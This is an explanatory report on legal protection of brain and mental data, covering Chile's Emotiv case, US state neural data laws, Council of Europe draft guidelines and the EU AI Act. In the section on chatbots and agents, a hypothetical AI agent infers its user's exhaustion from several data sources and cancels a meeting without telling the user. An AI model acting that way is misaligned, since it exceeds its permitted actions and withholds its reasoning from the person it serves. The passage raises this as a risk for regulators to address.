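After leaving the Senate, Girardi bought an Emotiv Insight, a consumer EEG headset. According to the case summary in the Mexican Supreme Court's *Girardi/Emotiv Inc* (SCJN, 2025), he followed the instructions to create an Emotiv cloud account, install the company's software and link the headset to his account. Emotiv's cloud stored his recordings, but he couldn't export them because he had chosen the free licence instead of the paid "PRO" version.

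Girardi filed a *recurso de protección*, a fast procedure for people who believe someone is violating or threatening their constitutional rights. He relied on four parts of article 19, which protect life and integrity, privacy, freedom of conscience, and property (Corte Suprema de Chile, 2023). He argued that other people could hack his brain data, sell it, trace it back to him or use it for purposes he hadn't agreed to.

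Girardi also relied on Law 19.628, Chile's 1999 data protection law, which gives people a right to have their personal data deleted. Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after users closed their accounts. Girardi asked the court to order the company to change its privacy policy, stop sales in Chile until it did, and delete his data immediately.

Emotiv replied that the Insight was not a medical device, that Girardi had expressly consented to the processing of his brain data and could withdraw his consent at any time, and that he had provided no evidence of actual harm. It also said it complied with Chilean law and with the European Union's stricter General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

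Emotiv's most important legal argument was that the research data was "statistical data" under the 1999 law, meaning data that no one can link to an identifiable person. The company said that it anonymized and encrypted this data and stored it separately from users' personal details. The law doesn't protect statistical data, so if Emotiv was right, Girardi couldn't use it to have the research data deleted.

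*Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* (Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, 2024) describes reports that two public bodies also submitted. The health authority reported that it had never evaluated the Insight and that the headset was on sale without all the relevant authorizations. The customs service reported that it couldn't find the customs certificate the headset needed.

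The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected Girardi's claim, but on August 9, 2023, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It found that Emotiv had violated his rights to integrity and privacy.

The court based much of its reasoning on consent, applying Law 20.120, which governs scientific research on human beings and requires detailed informed consent. It reasoned that Girardi had not agreed to take part in research by accepting the product's terms as a customer, and that anonymizing the data afterwards didn't remove the need for consent. The court also objected that Emotiv was selling the device before the authorities had evaluated it.

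The judges ordered Emotiv to delete all the information it had stored about Girardi's use of the headset. They also instructed the customs service and the health authority, the Instituto de Salud Pública (ISP), to use their powers to ensure that the sale and use of the device, and the handling of its data, complied with Chilean law. They did not ban sales or require a new privacy policy. Under Chile's Civil Code, a judgment binds only in the case it decides, so other Emotiv users did not automatically gain the same remedy.

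### The health authority's answer

The ISP published its assessment of the Insight in March 2024 and issued a formal resolution in May. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* explains that the decision depended on what the device was for, not on whether it recorded brain activity. Emotiv marketed the Insight for research and personal use rather than diagnosis or treatment, so the ISP concluded that it was not a medical device and fell outside the agency's ordinary powers.

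This left the Supreme Court's solution incomplete, because the court had relied on the ISP to evaluate the headset. Belisario and colleagues also criticized the judgment for never identifying the law that gave the ISP authority over such devices.

The ISP's distinction is common in medical regulation and makes sense for deciding which products need clinical evidence, but it is less useful for protecting mental privacy. A headset marketed for diagnosing depression would face a medical review, while one that gives a daily stress score could avoid it if the company made no medical claim, even if both used the same electrodes and stored the same recordings.

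### Who supervises a focus score?

Besides recording EEG, the Insight's software produces "performance metrics", detects facial expressions and lets wearers control things with "mental commands". Stanford Law School points out that the judgment clearly covers stored brain data but doesn't fully specify how the law should treat scores, profiles and other inferences that software later makes from it.

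Suppose a company deletes its customers' EEG recordings every night but keeps profiles of how well each person concentrates and sells them to employers. The constitution's wording seems to cover these profiles. A customer who found out could go to court, and the Emotiv case suggests that a judge might order the company to delete the profile. But that would help one person, and an employer might already have used the profile to reject their job application. A regulator could inspect the company's practices before anyone complained.

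Chile is preparing two laws that could help. The first, a bill known as Boletín 13.828-19, has been before Congress since 2020 and would implement the constitutional reform. It would require strict, specific informed consent for the use of neurotechnology and extend the rules on biomedical research to cover it. According to Belisario and colleagues, the bill would also require the ISP to authorize neurotechnology devices, as the Supreme Court had already assumed it should. This would address the problem of unreviewed headsets, but approving a device is different from supervising every score that software might later compute from its recordings.

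Doctors and legal scholars have criticized the bill for defining neurotechnology so broadly that it could restrict established treatments, including deep brain stimulation and electroconvulsive therapy. It could also affect brain monitoring during surgery. The bill would prohibit using brain-computer interfaces in patients who can't consent, and critics object that this could deny some of them their only means of communicating. Strict consent rules could also delay emergency care after a stroke, when a patient may be unable to consent.

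The Senate has passed the bill, but the Chamber of Deputies has not. The Chamber's science committee took it up in April 2026 and scheduled a session to hear experts, including Yuste, although Belisario and colleagues had thought the bill was unlikely to move forward again. No vote has been reported since then.

The other law, Law 21.719, is a general reform of data protection that Congress has already passed. It regulates how companies and public bodies process personal data, brings Chile closer to European standards and creates a Personal Data Protection Agency. It also gives health and biometric data stricter protection and gives people rights against decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling.

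Law 21.719 could fill much of the gap left by the ISP's decision, because it applies whether or not a product is medical. If a company links a focus score to an identifiable person, the score is personal data. So is a stress score from a watch, which the constitutional phrase about brain activity probably doesn't cover. It is less certain whether an ordinary focus score would count as sensitive data. A score used to infer a health condition would be more likely to.

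The new agency can't settle the question yet. Law 21.719 was due to take effect on December 1, 2026, but in September the government asked Congress to delay it by a year, according to Carey's *Government submits bill postponing by one year the entry into force* (2026). The Senate shortened the delay, and in November Congress approved October 15, 2027, as the new date. 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) reports that the law was postponed partly because the agency was not yet operating.

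The government's proposal left companies' substantive obligations unchanged but expanded the agency's governing council from three members to five, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). The final version provides for the council to be appointed early. The government hopes that the agency will explain how it plans to apply the law before October 2027, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). Until then, the postponement leaves Chileans with the 1999 law, which has no dedicated enforcement agency.

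### Would ordinary privacy law have been enough?

Belisario and colleagues argue that the constitutional reform was redundant. A separate provision of Article 19 already protected privacy and personal data, and Chilean statutes already covered sensitive data, informed consent and research on people. In their view, a new way to invade privacy doesn't require a new right, just as a new weapon doesn't change the right to life.

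They make a similar argument about the Emotiv judgment. Girardi wanted Emotiv to delete data about him, and the 1999 law already gave him a right to have personal data deleted. The Supreme Court could have decided whether brain data is personal data, and whether it is sensitive, and then applied that right. Instead, it left both questions open and relied on the law about scientific research, without explaining why data protection law was insufficient. Its judgment therefore gives little guidance to a company or court dealing with brain data that nobody has used for research.

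Belisario and colleagues also describe the case as staged to build support for the pending bill. Girardi was one of the reform's main authors, understood the technology unusually well and chose to accept Emotiv's terms. This may explain why the case attracted so much attention, but it doesn't show that his claim was wrong, because a company should still have duties to a customer who is well informed.

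Supporters of the reform reply that existing law was not enough. In their 2020 motion, Girardi and the other senators argued that human rights have often developed in response to new technology. For example, the spread of computers led German courts to recognize people's right to control information about themselves. In *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* (Spichak, 2025), Yuste said that data privacy law doesn't adequately cover neurorights and called some of the criticism "poorly informed". He also suggested that some critics may receive money from industry, though the experts Spichak interviewed said they had received none from neurotechnology companies.

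Yuste's Neurorights Foundation examined 30 user agreements from consumer neurotechnology companies and found that 29 gave the company rights over the user's data. This is good evidence that companies ask for very broad permission, but weaker evidence that Chile needed a constitutional amendment, because a court or regulator might refuse to enforce such terms under ordinary privacy law.

Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues give two more specific reasons to doubt that data protection law is sufficient. The law applies only to identifiable people, and brain recordings that seem anonymous today might become identifiable as technology improves. They argue that it also focuses on individual pieces of data and pays too little attention to what someone can work out from them. But they accept that the Supreme Court could have interpreted the existing law to treat Girardi's brain data as sensitive.

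The problem of anonymous data, though real, does little to justify the reform in Girardi's case. If Emotiv could find his recordings in its research database, they were still linked to him and so were arguably personal data under the old law. If it couldn't find them, a constitutional right wouldn't have helped it delete them. So the critics are probably right that ordinary law could have supported the deletion order.

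The reform may prove more useful in disputes about inferences. Stanford Law School notes that it gives information derived from brain activity a distinct constitutional status, which ordinary privacy law doesn't. A future court could use that status to protect a score or profile even if a statute was unclear. The court in the Emotiv case didn't have to decide what a company may infer from a person's EEG.

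### Elsewhere in Latin America

Other countries in the region have taken up the idea, mostly through proposals. In Mexico, *Iniciativa con proyecto de decreto por el que se expide la Ley* (Lagunes Soto Ruíz, 2024) proposed a general law on neurorights and neurotechnology. In Argentina, the bill *Ley de protección de la actividad cerebral, privacidad mental y neurodatos* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2025) would protect brain activity, mental privacy and neural data. Uruguay and Brazil have considered constitutional protections, and the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul added mental integrity to its constitution in 2023.

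## What do Colorado and the other US states protect?

The United States has no equivalent of Chile's constitutional protection of brain activity, but at least six states have passed laws on neural data since 2024, mostly by adding it to the sensitive data their consumer privacy laws already protected. These laws protect people who wear EEG headbands more than people whose watch or keyboard reveals similar information. Colorado's law, the first, may not require consent even for a typical headband because of how legislators worded one definition.

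### Colorado's definition

Sean Pauzauskie, a hospital neurologist, proposed Colorado's law to state representative Cathy Kipp. The Colorado Sun reports that he was worried because devices his epilepsy patients used were also sold online, without the privacy rules that apply in medicine. According to the Neurorights Foundation's briefing *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, the bill passed 61 to 1 in the House and 34 to 0 in the Senate. It took effect on August 7, 2024.

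Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) amends the Colorado Privacy Act in three steps:

1. It defines neural data as information that comes from measuring a person's central or peripheral nervous system and that a device can process or help to process. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body.
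2. It defines biological data as data from measuring or analysing a person's body, including its "neural properties", that someone uses or intends to use "for identification purposes". It then adds that biological data "includes neural data".
3. It adds biological data to the list of sensitive data.

The condition about a device excludes very little, since software can process any digital recording. But neural data counts as sensitive only as a kind of biological data, and biological data qualifies only if it is used for identification.

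If that condition applies to neural data, the law covers a headband that unlocks a phone by recognizing its wearer's EEG, but not one that turns the same EEG into a focus score. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) points out that companies don't currently use neural data to identify people, so the law might cover few consumer products or none. Showing that a recording *could* identify someone wouldn't be enough. The same list includes genetic and biometric data that "may be processed" for identification, but biological data only if it is used or intended to be used for that purpose.

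There are good arguments that the legislature meant to cover all neural data. The bill's opening declaration lists biological data and neural data separately and attaches the identification condition only to biological data. It also describes consumer devices outside medical settings as the problem, and a law that left out nearly all of them would make little sense. The definition of biological data already mentions neural properties, so the sentence about including neural data would add almost nothing if the condition still applied to neural data.

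But a declaration of purpose usually carries less weight than the definitions, and "includes" can introduce an example of a category as easily as an addition to it. The broader reading fits the bill's purpose better, but the wording gives a headset company a serious argument that it doesn't need consent.

A company must get consent before processing sensitive data. Spivack and Victory (2025), in *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025*, describe further duties in Colorado's rules. If someone withdraws consent, the company must delete the data or make it permanently anonymous or inaccessible within a reasonable time. The company must also ask for consent again if someone hasn't interacted with it for 24 months.

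Even on the narrow reading, EEG data linked to a customer is ordinary personal data, which the customer can ask the company to delete. Colorado also requires consent for data that reveals a health condition, so a company whose headband screened for depression would need consent whether or not its data counted as neural data.

### How the other states differ

Delaware's governor signed HB 380 into law on September 2, 2026, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026). The table compares the six states.

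| State | In force | Which organizations | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Those with data on over 100,000 people a year, or 25,000 if they profit from selling it | Consent, possibly only if the data is used for identification |
| California | January 2025 | Businesses with revenue over $25 million, data on 100,000 residents or households, or at least half their revenue from selling data | Customers can limit use of the data |
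| Montana | October 2025 | Possibly only those that handle genetic data | Express consent, and separate consent for sharing, research or marketing |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Any business that controls sensitive data | Consent, and a ban on sale without consent |
| Delaware | January 2027 | Those with data on 10,000 residents, or 5,000 if over 20% of revenue comes from selling data | Consent, and sale only when strictly necessary for a service the customer requested |
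| Vermont | January 2028 | Those with sensitive data on 3,000 residents, or 35,000 residents' personal data, or 3,000 residents' data for sale | Consent, and a ban on sale without consent |

California's definition of neural data covers the central and peripheral nervous systems but excludes information "inferred from nonneural information". Companies don't need consent in advance, but customers can tell a company to use their neural data only for what the service reasonably requires and certain other permitted purposes. This right applies only when the company collects or processes the data to infer characteristics about the customer. That condition is much more useful for mental privacy than Colorado's, because a focus score is an inference about the wearer.

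Montana's duties are among the strictest. Companies must also run a security programme, let customers delete their data, and keep it out of countries that the US government has sanctioned or classed as foreign adversaries. But these duties are in the state's Genetic Information Privacy Act, whose definition of a covered "entity" refers to companies that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data. Read literally, this definition would exempt a headset maker that never handles DNA. Victory suggests legislators may have carried it over by accident. Daniel Zolnikov, the senator who sponsored the law, considers it a blueprint for a national one. A national version would need to fix this problem.

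Connecticut and Vermont protect only data from the central nervous system. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance* (2026), accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, nor does agreement that a company obtains through a manipulative design. Even with consent, the processing must be reasonably necessary for the purposes for which the company collected the data.

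It isn't clear how much that second requirement will restrict companies. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), a law firm's analysis, discusses a company that uses customers' EEG to train its own focus-tracking model. The company could credibly argue that this is necessary because it improves the product those customers signed up for. A harder case is a company that says from the start that it collects EEG partly to license it to others, then argues that licensing is necessary for that purpose. If courts accepted this argument, the requirement would protect people only when a company's stated purposes didn't cover what it did with their data.

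Vermont's second law, the General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026), recognizes six rights, including mental and neural data privacy and freedom of thought, but contains no definitions, duties for companies or penalties. The original bill would have required written consent before anyone recorded neural data from a brain-computer interface, and let people sue over violations. Legislators removed those provisions and asked an advisory council to report by January 15, 2027.

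Workers get less protection. Vermont's privacy act exempts data that an employer collects and uses in the context of a person's job or job application, so it probably wouldn't cover an office headset that monitors employees' attention. Delaware's law could help job applicants when another company supplies a score to the employer. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, a company that gives an employer a report for a hiring decision must first sign a contract with that employer. The contract must require the employer to tell rejected applicants which personal data it relied on and that they can ask for a human review, though there are exceptions to the review.

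Cooley (2026) counted nine bills on neural data in six states in the first six weeks of 2026. Some recent bills address the workplace. California's AB 1883 proposed to ban workplace surveillance tools that collect neural data or recognize emotions, and Illinois's SB 2994 proposed to stop employers from using such data in decisions about staff. A Virginia subcommittee halted that state's bill in February.

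### Four products under these laws

The next table applies five of the laws to four products. It leaves out Delaware, whose most distinctive rule concerns inferences. Its entries are interpretations of the statutes' wording, not court decisions.

| Product | Colorado | California | Montana | Connecticut and Vermont |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus score from an EEG headband | Probably neural data. Doubtful whether consent is required | Probably neural data. Customers can limit its use | Probably neural data. Doubtful whether the duties apply | Probably neural data. Consent required |
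| Gestures decoded by a muscle-sensing wristband | Doubtful. Even if neural data, the consent duty is doubtful | Doubtful. No right to limit use unless the company infers characteristics | Doubtful, because the law excludes "motor activity" | Probably not neural data. Ordinary privacy rules apply |
| Stress score from a watch | Doubtful. Even if neural data, the consent duty is doubtful | Probably not neural data. Ordinary privacy rules apply | Probably not neural data. This law doesn't apply | Probably not neural data. Consent required if used to identify a health condition |
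| Mood guessed from typing | Probably not neural data. Consent required if it reveals a health condition | Not neural data. Ordinary privacy rules apply | Not neural data. This law doesn't apply | Not neural data. Consent required if used to identify a health condition |

The headband is the easiest case. The definitions cover information generated by measuring the nervous system, and a focus score calculated from EEG exists only because of such a measurement, so a company would have a weak argument that the laws protect only the EEG. California excludes inferences from *nonneural* information, which implies that inferences from neural information can count. Vermont's definition of personal data explicitly includes inferences, and people can ask to see the inferences a company has made about them.

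The wristband is harder to classify because it records muscle activity directly and the nerves that control the muscles only indirectly. A court could reasonably decide either way under the Colorado and California definitions. Even the Connecticut and Vermont readings leave some room for argument, because those nerves carry commands from the central nervous system.

A watch measures blood flow and skin, which are further removed from neural activity, although nerves influence the pulse and sweat glands. Montana excludes the "downstream physical effects" of neural activity, such as breathing rate and pupil dilation, and pulse seems to belong in the same group. Colorado has no such exclusion. Victory warns that under a broad definition even the movement of a computer mouse could technically count as neural data, since the nervous system controls it. Treating all typing as sensitive would be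 unworkable, so a court would probably look for a way to avoid it.

Delaware's new law treats an inference as sensitive when a company uses it to reveal or identify something in a sensitive category, such as a health condition. An app that guessed from someone's typing, or from any other data, that they had depression would therefore need consent. A guess that they were in a bad mood probably wouldn't qualify, because an ordinary mood isn't a listed category.

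The states excluded data from watches and keyboards largely on purpose. The Neurorights Foundation advises states not to combine protection for neural data with protection for inferences from other sensors. It reports that the first four states all considered and rejected the broader approach, and that each kind of sensor data has its own industry opposed to regulation. This is plausible political advice, but the foundation's briefing also calls the other data "much less sensitive", which fits poorly with the evidence. Apple's models detected signs of depression, smoking and pregnancy in watch data, while the best study of a consumer headband tracked only how focused people felt over 15 minutes. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, among others, criticizes laws that single out neural data.

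### The audit of 30 companies

Supporters of these laws often cite an audit that the Neurorights Foundation published in 2024. The foundation examined the user agreements and privacy policies of 30 companies whose neurotechnology products people could buy online. The Colorado Sun reports that 29 of the 30 had access to customers' brain data and provided "no meaningful limitations to this access". Almost all could share data with third parties.

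The audit shows only what companies' terms allow. A company might reserve the right to share EEG data and never share any. The foundation also campaigns for these laws, and Pauzauskie is its medical director. Still, the audit is evidence for a consent requirement, because it suggests that customers can't rely on the companies' terms to protect them. It is weaker evidence that neural data needs a special law, because an audit limited to neurotechnology companies can't show whether their terms are worse than those of watch makers or ordinary apps.

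### Federal law

The main federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to most healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors who handle patient data for them. It generally doesn't apply to a company that sells EEG headbands directly to consumers. HIPAA protects a patient's EEG when a hospital records it, but usually not when the same person records it at home with the same device bought online.

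The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. If a headset company promises never to share brain data and then sells it, the FTC can treat that as deception. But the audit suggests that many companies make no such promise. Without one, the FTC would usually have to show that the practice was unfair, which requires substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits didn't outweigh. In April 2025, several Democratic senators asked the FTC to investigate whether companies were exploiting consumers' brain data. An FTC spokesperson told KFF Health News only that the agency had received the letter.

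The proposed Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, would direct the FTC to study neural data and related data, such as heart-rate variability and eye movements, and recommend how to regulate them. It would not itself require companies to get consent. The bill was still awaiting action in Congress in April 2026, according to Machine Herald's *Neural Data Privacy Bills Sweep Across US States* (2026), an AI-written news article.

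Another federal proposal, the SECURE Data Act, could weaken the state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, warns in *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) that the act would prevent states from passing stronger privacy protections.

### Enforcement so far

It is unclear whether any state has enforced its rules on neural data. Delaware's and Vermont's aren't in force yet, and Connecticut's have been in force only since July 2026. Colorado and California have had more time, but neither Cooley's survey nor the Neurorights Foundation's briefing describes a case there. Both documents mainly cover what the laws require, so the lack of a case in them is only weak evidence that none exists.

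Only the attorney general will be able to enforce Vermont's law, and customers won't be able to sue under it. Until June 30, 2029, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking legal action, if the attorney general decides that the company can fix it.

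## What is the Council of Europe proposing?

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, is drafting two sets of guidelines, one on neurotechnology and one on language models. Both deal with inferences about people's minds. The neurotechnology draft counts data from watches and behaviour as mental information, as well as brain recordings, so it is broader than most American state laws. The guidelines would not be binding, and the treaty they interpret isn't in force yet. The responsible committee planned to adopt the neurotechnology text in November 2026, but its adoption is unconfirmed.

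### The treaty behind the guidelines

Both drafts interpret Convention 108, a data protection treaty from 1981, and its modernized version, Convention 108+. Countries outside Europe can join, as Argentina, Uruguay and Senegal have. States that join must put the treaty's principles into their own law, such as the requirements that organizations use personal data only for specified, legitimate purposes and keep it accurate and secure.

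Article 10 of Convention 108+ also requires an organization to examine, before it starts using data, how that use is likely to affect people's rights, and to design the system to minimize the risk. Article 9 gives people the right to have their views considered in any significant decision about them that is based solely on automated processing.

Convention 108+ needs 38 ratifications to enter into force. It had 34 in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *50th Plenary Meeting Abridged Report* (2026), and another 12 states had signed but not ratified it. The delay matters less in the European Union, where the GDPR already imposes similar duties.

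A committee of representatives from the treaty's member states writes the guidelines to explain how it interprets the treaty. A state or company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring the guidelines. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neuroscience and neurotechnologies* (2026) acknowledge that whether to regulate "is a sovereign decision of countries". *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the August 2026 draft on language models as stating that the guidelines "neither create new rights nor impose obligations additional to" those in the treaty.

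The guidelines could still have influence. A national regulator deciding whether a focus score is sensitive data might follow the committee's interpretation. The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments do bind states, has cited Convention 108 in privacy cases. But a headset owner couldn't sue a company just for breaching a guideline.

### What counts as information about the mind

The neurotechnology draft of 11 February 2026 is a working text. Square brackets mark wording the committee had not settled, and later versions may also have changed the unbracketed text.

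The draft defines neural data as all personal data derived from a person's brain or nervous system. This includes data from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, which Connecticut and Vermont leave out. The word "derived" suggests that a focus score calculated from an EEG recording also counts as neural data. The definition covers only data about identifiable people, although the drafters warn that anonymized neural data might still be traceable to individuals.

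The drafters had not agreed on how sensitive neural data is. A bracketed passage calls it sensitive "in many cases", depending on the context, but the text that follows calls it "inherently sensitive". If it is inherently sensitive, the EEG from a gaming headset would always need the stricter safeguards that the treaty requires for sensitive data. It might need them only when a company used it to reveal something like an illness if sensitivity depends on the context.

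Mental information is a separate and broader category. It covers thoughts, beliefs, preferences, emotions, memories, intentions and cognitive capacities, whether the information comes from neural activity or from other sources such as behavioural data, people's own reports, psychological tests, and wearable or ambient sensors. It should get heightened protection when it can identify or help someone infer sensitive attributes.

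Including other sources matters because watch data can also contain signs of depression, and Chile's constitutional wording and California's definition of neural data probably don't cover it. Under the draft, an estimate of depression would be mental information whether it came from EEG, a pulse sensor or typing.

The definition of mental information is broad enough to include a diary entry or a record of someone's favourite films, so the protection depends heavily on what regulators consider a sensitive attribute. The recommendations are much narrower than the definition. Most concern neural data or neurotechnology, so a watch company that uses neither might find little in them that applies to its stress score.

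The draft treats mental privacy as part of the existing right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. This protects people's thoughts, emotions and intentions from unlawful or non-consensual access, use, manipulation or disclosure. It covers both what people express and what others infer from their brain data or behaviour. Unlike Chile, the Council of Europe would not need to amend a constitution or treaty to recognize mental privacy. A state can interfere with it only if the state has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and the interference is necessary and proportionate.

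### Four kinds of inference

The drafters want regulators to look at what someone can infer from neural data, alone or in combination with behavioural, biometric or social media data. They name four kinds of inference that may carry heightened risk:

- visual or semantic content decoded from brain activity, such as what a person is seeing or the meaning of words they are hearing
- emotions and other affective states
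- predictions about neurological or psychiatric conditions
- predictions about intentions, preferences or future behaviour

The drafters left the list unbracketed, but they bracketed the sentence that would give it practical effect by calling for additional safeguards when processing generates such inferences. They also bracketed the words "capable of" within that sentence, leaving open whether the safeguards should apply when processing is merely *capable of* generating the inferences. If those words stay, the safeguards could apply to a company that only stores raw EEG, since someone might later run a decoder on it. Otherwise, the company might need the safeguards only once it made such an inference.

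The bracketed sentence would matter most for emotions and preferences. Article 6 of Convention 108+ requires extra safeguards for data that reveals things such as a person's health, political opinions, religious beliefs or sex life. A prediction of schizophrenia clearly concerns health, but the article doesn't list boredom or a preference for one brand of coffee. If the committee dropped the sentence, a weaker one outside brackets would remain, under which states should consider how sensitive the likely inferences are when they decide whether neural data needs enhanced safeguards.

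Some of the most common claims about consumer headsets don't fit well into any of the four categories. Stress is probably an affective state, but attention, fatigue and mental workload are harder to place, as is the P300 recognition test. The categories are only examples, so a regulator could add these.

The categories also don't distinguish well-supported inferences, such as decoding some silent speech from implants, from those that rest on disputed labels, such as emotion recognition. Under the proposal, the aims of neurotechnology should rest on publicly available scientific evidence. But companies aren't asked to show that a decoder works on people outside its training data, which would be a useful test before anyone relied on its output.

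### Impact assessments, closed systems and children

The draft encourages a "Mental Data Protection Impact Assessment", which Marcello Ienca, one of the committee's expert advisers, proposed with the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri in 2022. A developer would first do the ordinary privacy assessment that Article 10 requires. It could then do a wider human rights assessment with particular attention to mental risks, including how likely the system is to produce sensitive inferences about mental content, emotions, health or behaviour. For example, the maker of a focus headband might have to consider whether the same recordings could reveal epilepsy.

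This could catch problems that a company would miss by considering only the features it planned to sell. But the draft has no finished assessment method. It doesn't set a level of risk at which a company must abandon a product, and it invites regulators to help develop the details.

The draft also raises the possibility of allowing neural data processing only in a closed environment, such as the headset itself or a dedicated system kept away from general use on the internet. It asks states to consider this carefully but doesn't tell them to require it, though a later passage refers to closed processing "as recommended above". A bracketed list of emergency measures also includes closed environments, along with a kill switch and strong encryption.

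A strict version of the rule could have stopped Emotiv from keeping Guido Girardi's recordings in its ordinary cloud service. It could also make it harder to pool many people's EEG recordings to train better decoders, unless shared research systems counted as closed. It would do little to protect an employee whose manager could read the score on the device's screen.

The draft invites states to consider banning neuromarketing, behavioural profiling and manipulative uses that target children. It also suggests ethical review and age-appropriate consent for research and permitted commercial uses. These passages aren't in brackets, but they are inconsistent, because the draft also says developers "must not" use neuromarketing, manipulation or covert profiling on vulnerable people "without rigorous safeguards and legal basis", which implies that they sometimes could.

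It is also unclear whether the proposed ban would cover the attention headbands that BrainCo supplied to Chinese schools. A live record of each child's attention looks like behavioural profiling, but a school could describe it as a teaching aid. Workers get even less protection, because the draft contains no specific recommendation for employers and its warning about coercive uses where there is an imbalance of power is in brackets.

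Another bracketed section would make neuroscience research easier, for example through faster approval of studies that use anonymized neural data or devices that don't require surgery. This could spare low-risk studies unnecessary delay. But the drafters themselves warn that anonymized neural data may be traceable and that devices worn outside the body can still be intrusive.

### How the text changed

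The work began with a 2024 expert report by Ienca and Eduardo Bertoni, a law professor. In draft guidelines that built on it the same year, the Council of Europe described Convention 108 as "a robust framework" for neural data. By September 2025, it had added that neural data requires "additional normative efforts to interpret and adapt" the treaty's principles. The drafters were still interpreting existing law, but were more open about how much interpretation it needed.

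The drafts of September and October 2025 went through the principles of data protection one by one, while the February 2026 version has general recommendations followed by separate chapters for policymakers and regulators and for companies. The definitions had also become more settled, since one 2025 draft had them in brackets and the February text did not.

The committee discussed several versions of the guidelines at its plenary meeting in June 2026 but adopted none of them. The agenda listed a new draft and a separate proposal from the experts. According to the Council of Europe report of the meeting, the committee told its secretariat to prepare another version by 18 June and gave national delegations until 2 July to comment. It aimed to finalize and adopt the guidelines at its plenary of 18–20 November. No report of the outcome of that meeting has appeared, so the February wording shows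 what was under discussion and may differ from the final text.

### The biomedicine committee

A separate Council of Europe committee, on human rights in biomedicine and health, held a round table on neurotechnology with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2021. According to a later Council of Europe report, the main conclusion was that specific neurorights might become important but that it could be premature to develop them.

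The committee returned to the question at a workshop in November 2025. In its summary of the workshop, the Council of Europe emphasizes that the European Convention on Human Rights is a "living instrument", meaning that judges can apply its existing rights to new circumstances. The Chilean critics who thought their country's constitutional reform was redundant took a similar position. Relying on existing rights avoids years of negotiation over new ones, but leaves people uncertain about their protection until a suitable case reaches a court.

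The next steps are modest. According to the Council of Europe's *9th meeting Report* (2026), the workshop's rapporteurs suggested a short policy brief and a trial of a toolkit for anticipating the effects of neurotechnology. The biomedicine committee agreed to draw other committees' attention to the workshop's conclusions, including those on freedom of thought. That right could matter a great deal for mind-reading technology because the Convention allows exceptions to privacy but none to the freedom to hold an unexpressed thought.

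### Inferences by chatbots and agents

The data protection committee's other guidelines cover language models and the systems built around them. They follow an expert report, *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Barberá and Popa-Fabre, 2025), which the committee endorsed in June 2025. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Council of Europe draft LLM guidelines* (2026), calls the May 2026 version a "structured warning" that many familiar design choices fit poorly with long-standing data protection principles.

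The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (May 2026 version) warn that a chatbot may infer emotions, intentions and vulnerabilities from a small amount of conversation. They also list data that can serve as a proxy for mental states, including pupil size, eye movements, reaction times on a touchscreen, sleep records and voice recordings. An assistant that combined such data could process sensitive information that nobody deliberately collected.

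The draft is more convincing about the privacy risk than about what these proxies can show. It says that sleep and physiological data may indicate stress or mental health problems, but gives no error rates. The evidence for watch stress scores is weak, and pupil size also changes with light, so an assistant that treated either signal as a reliable sign of someone's feelings would often be wrong.

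The draft offers some protection against such mistakes by applying the treaty's principle of accuracy to a system's inferences and generated text as well as its training data. If an employer receives a false statement from an AI assistant that a worker is depressed, that statement can count as inaccurate personal data about the worker, even though the system made it up. The worker could have grounds to demand a correction, but would first have to find out that the statement existed.

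AI agents add to the risk because they can fetch data from several services and act on it. An agent might combine a calendar, messages and a watch's sleep record, conclude that its user is exhausted, and cancel a meeting without mentioning the conclusion. According to Rijo, the August version states that a system may still be processing personal data when none appears in the original input or the final output.

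That version also recommends that organizations keep an inventory of an agent's models, tools, memory stores and data flows, and limit its access to what the task requires. Permission to read data should be separate from permission to change or send it, so an agent that can read a sleep record wouldn't automatically be allowed to forward it. A person should have real authority to stop an action with significant or irreversible effects before the agent takes it.

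The May draft goes further in one respect, stating that completing a risk assessment doesn't make a practice lawful and that some uses should not go ahead if safeguards can't reduce the risk enough. It suggests restricting profiles and behavioural predictions that draw on sensitive data, but doesn't specify which inferences an assistant must refuse to make.

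## What do the European Union and the UN bodies prohibit or recommend?

The European Union's AI Act bans employers and schools from using AI to infer emotions from people's bodies or behaviour. It also bans systems that use biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation, and that ban isn't limited to work and education. UNESCO, the OECD and the UN Secretary-General have published recommendations about brain data, but unlike the Act, these don't bind governments or companies.

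### Emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits selling or using an AI system to infer emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and covers both developers and the organizations that use their systems. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

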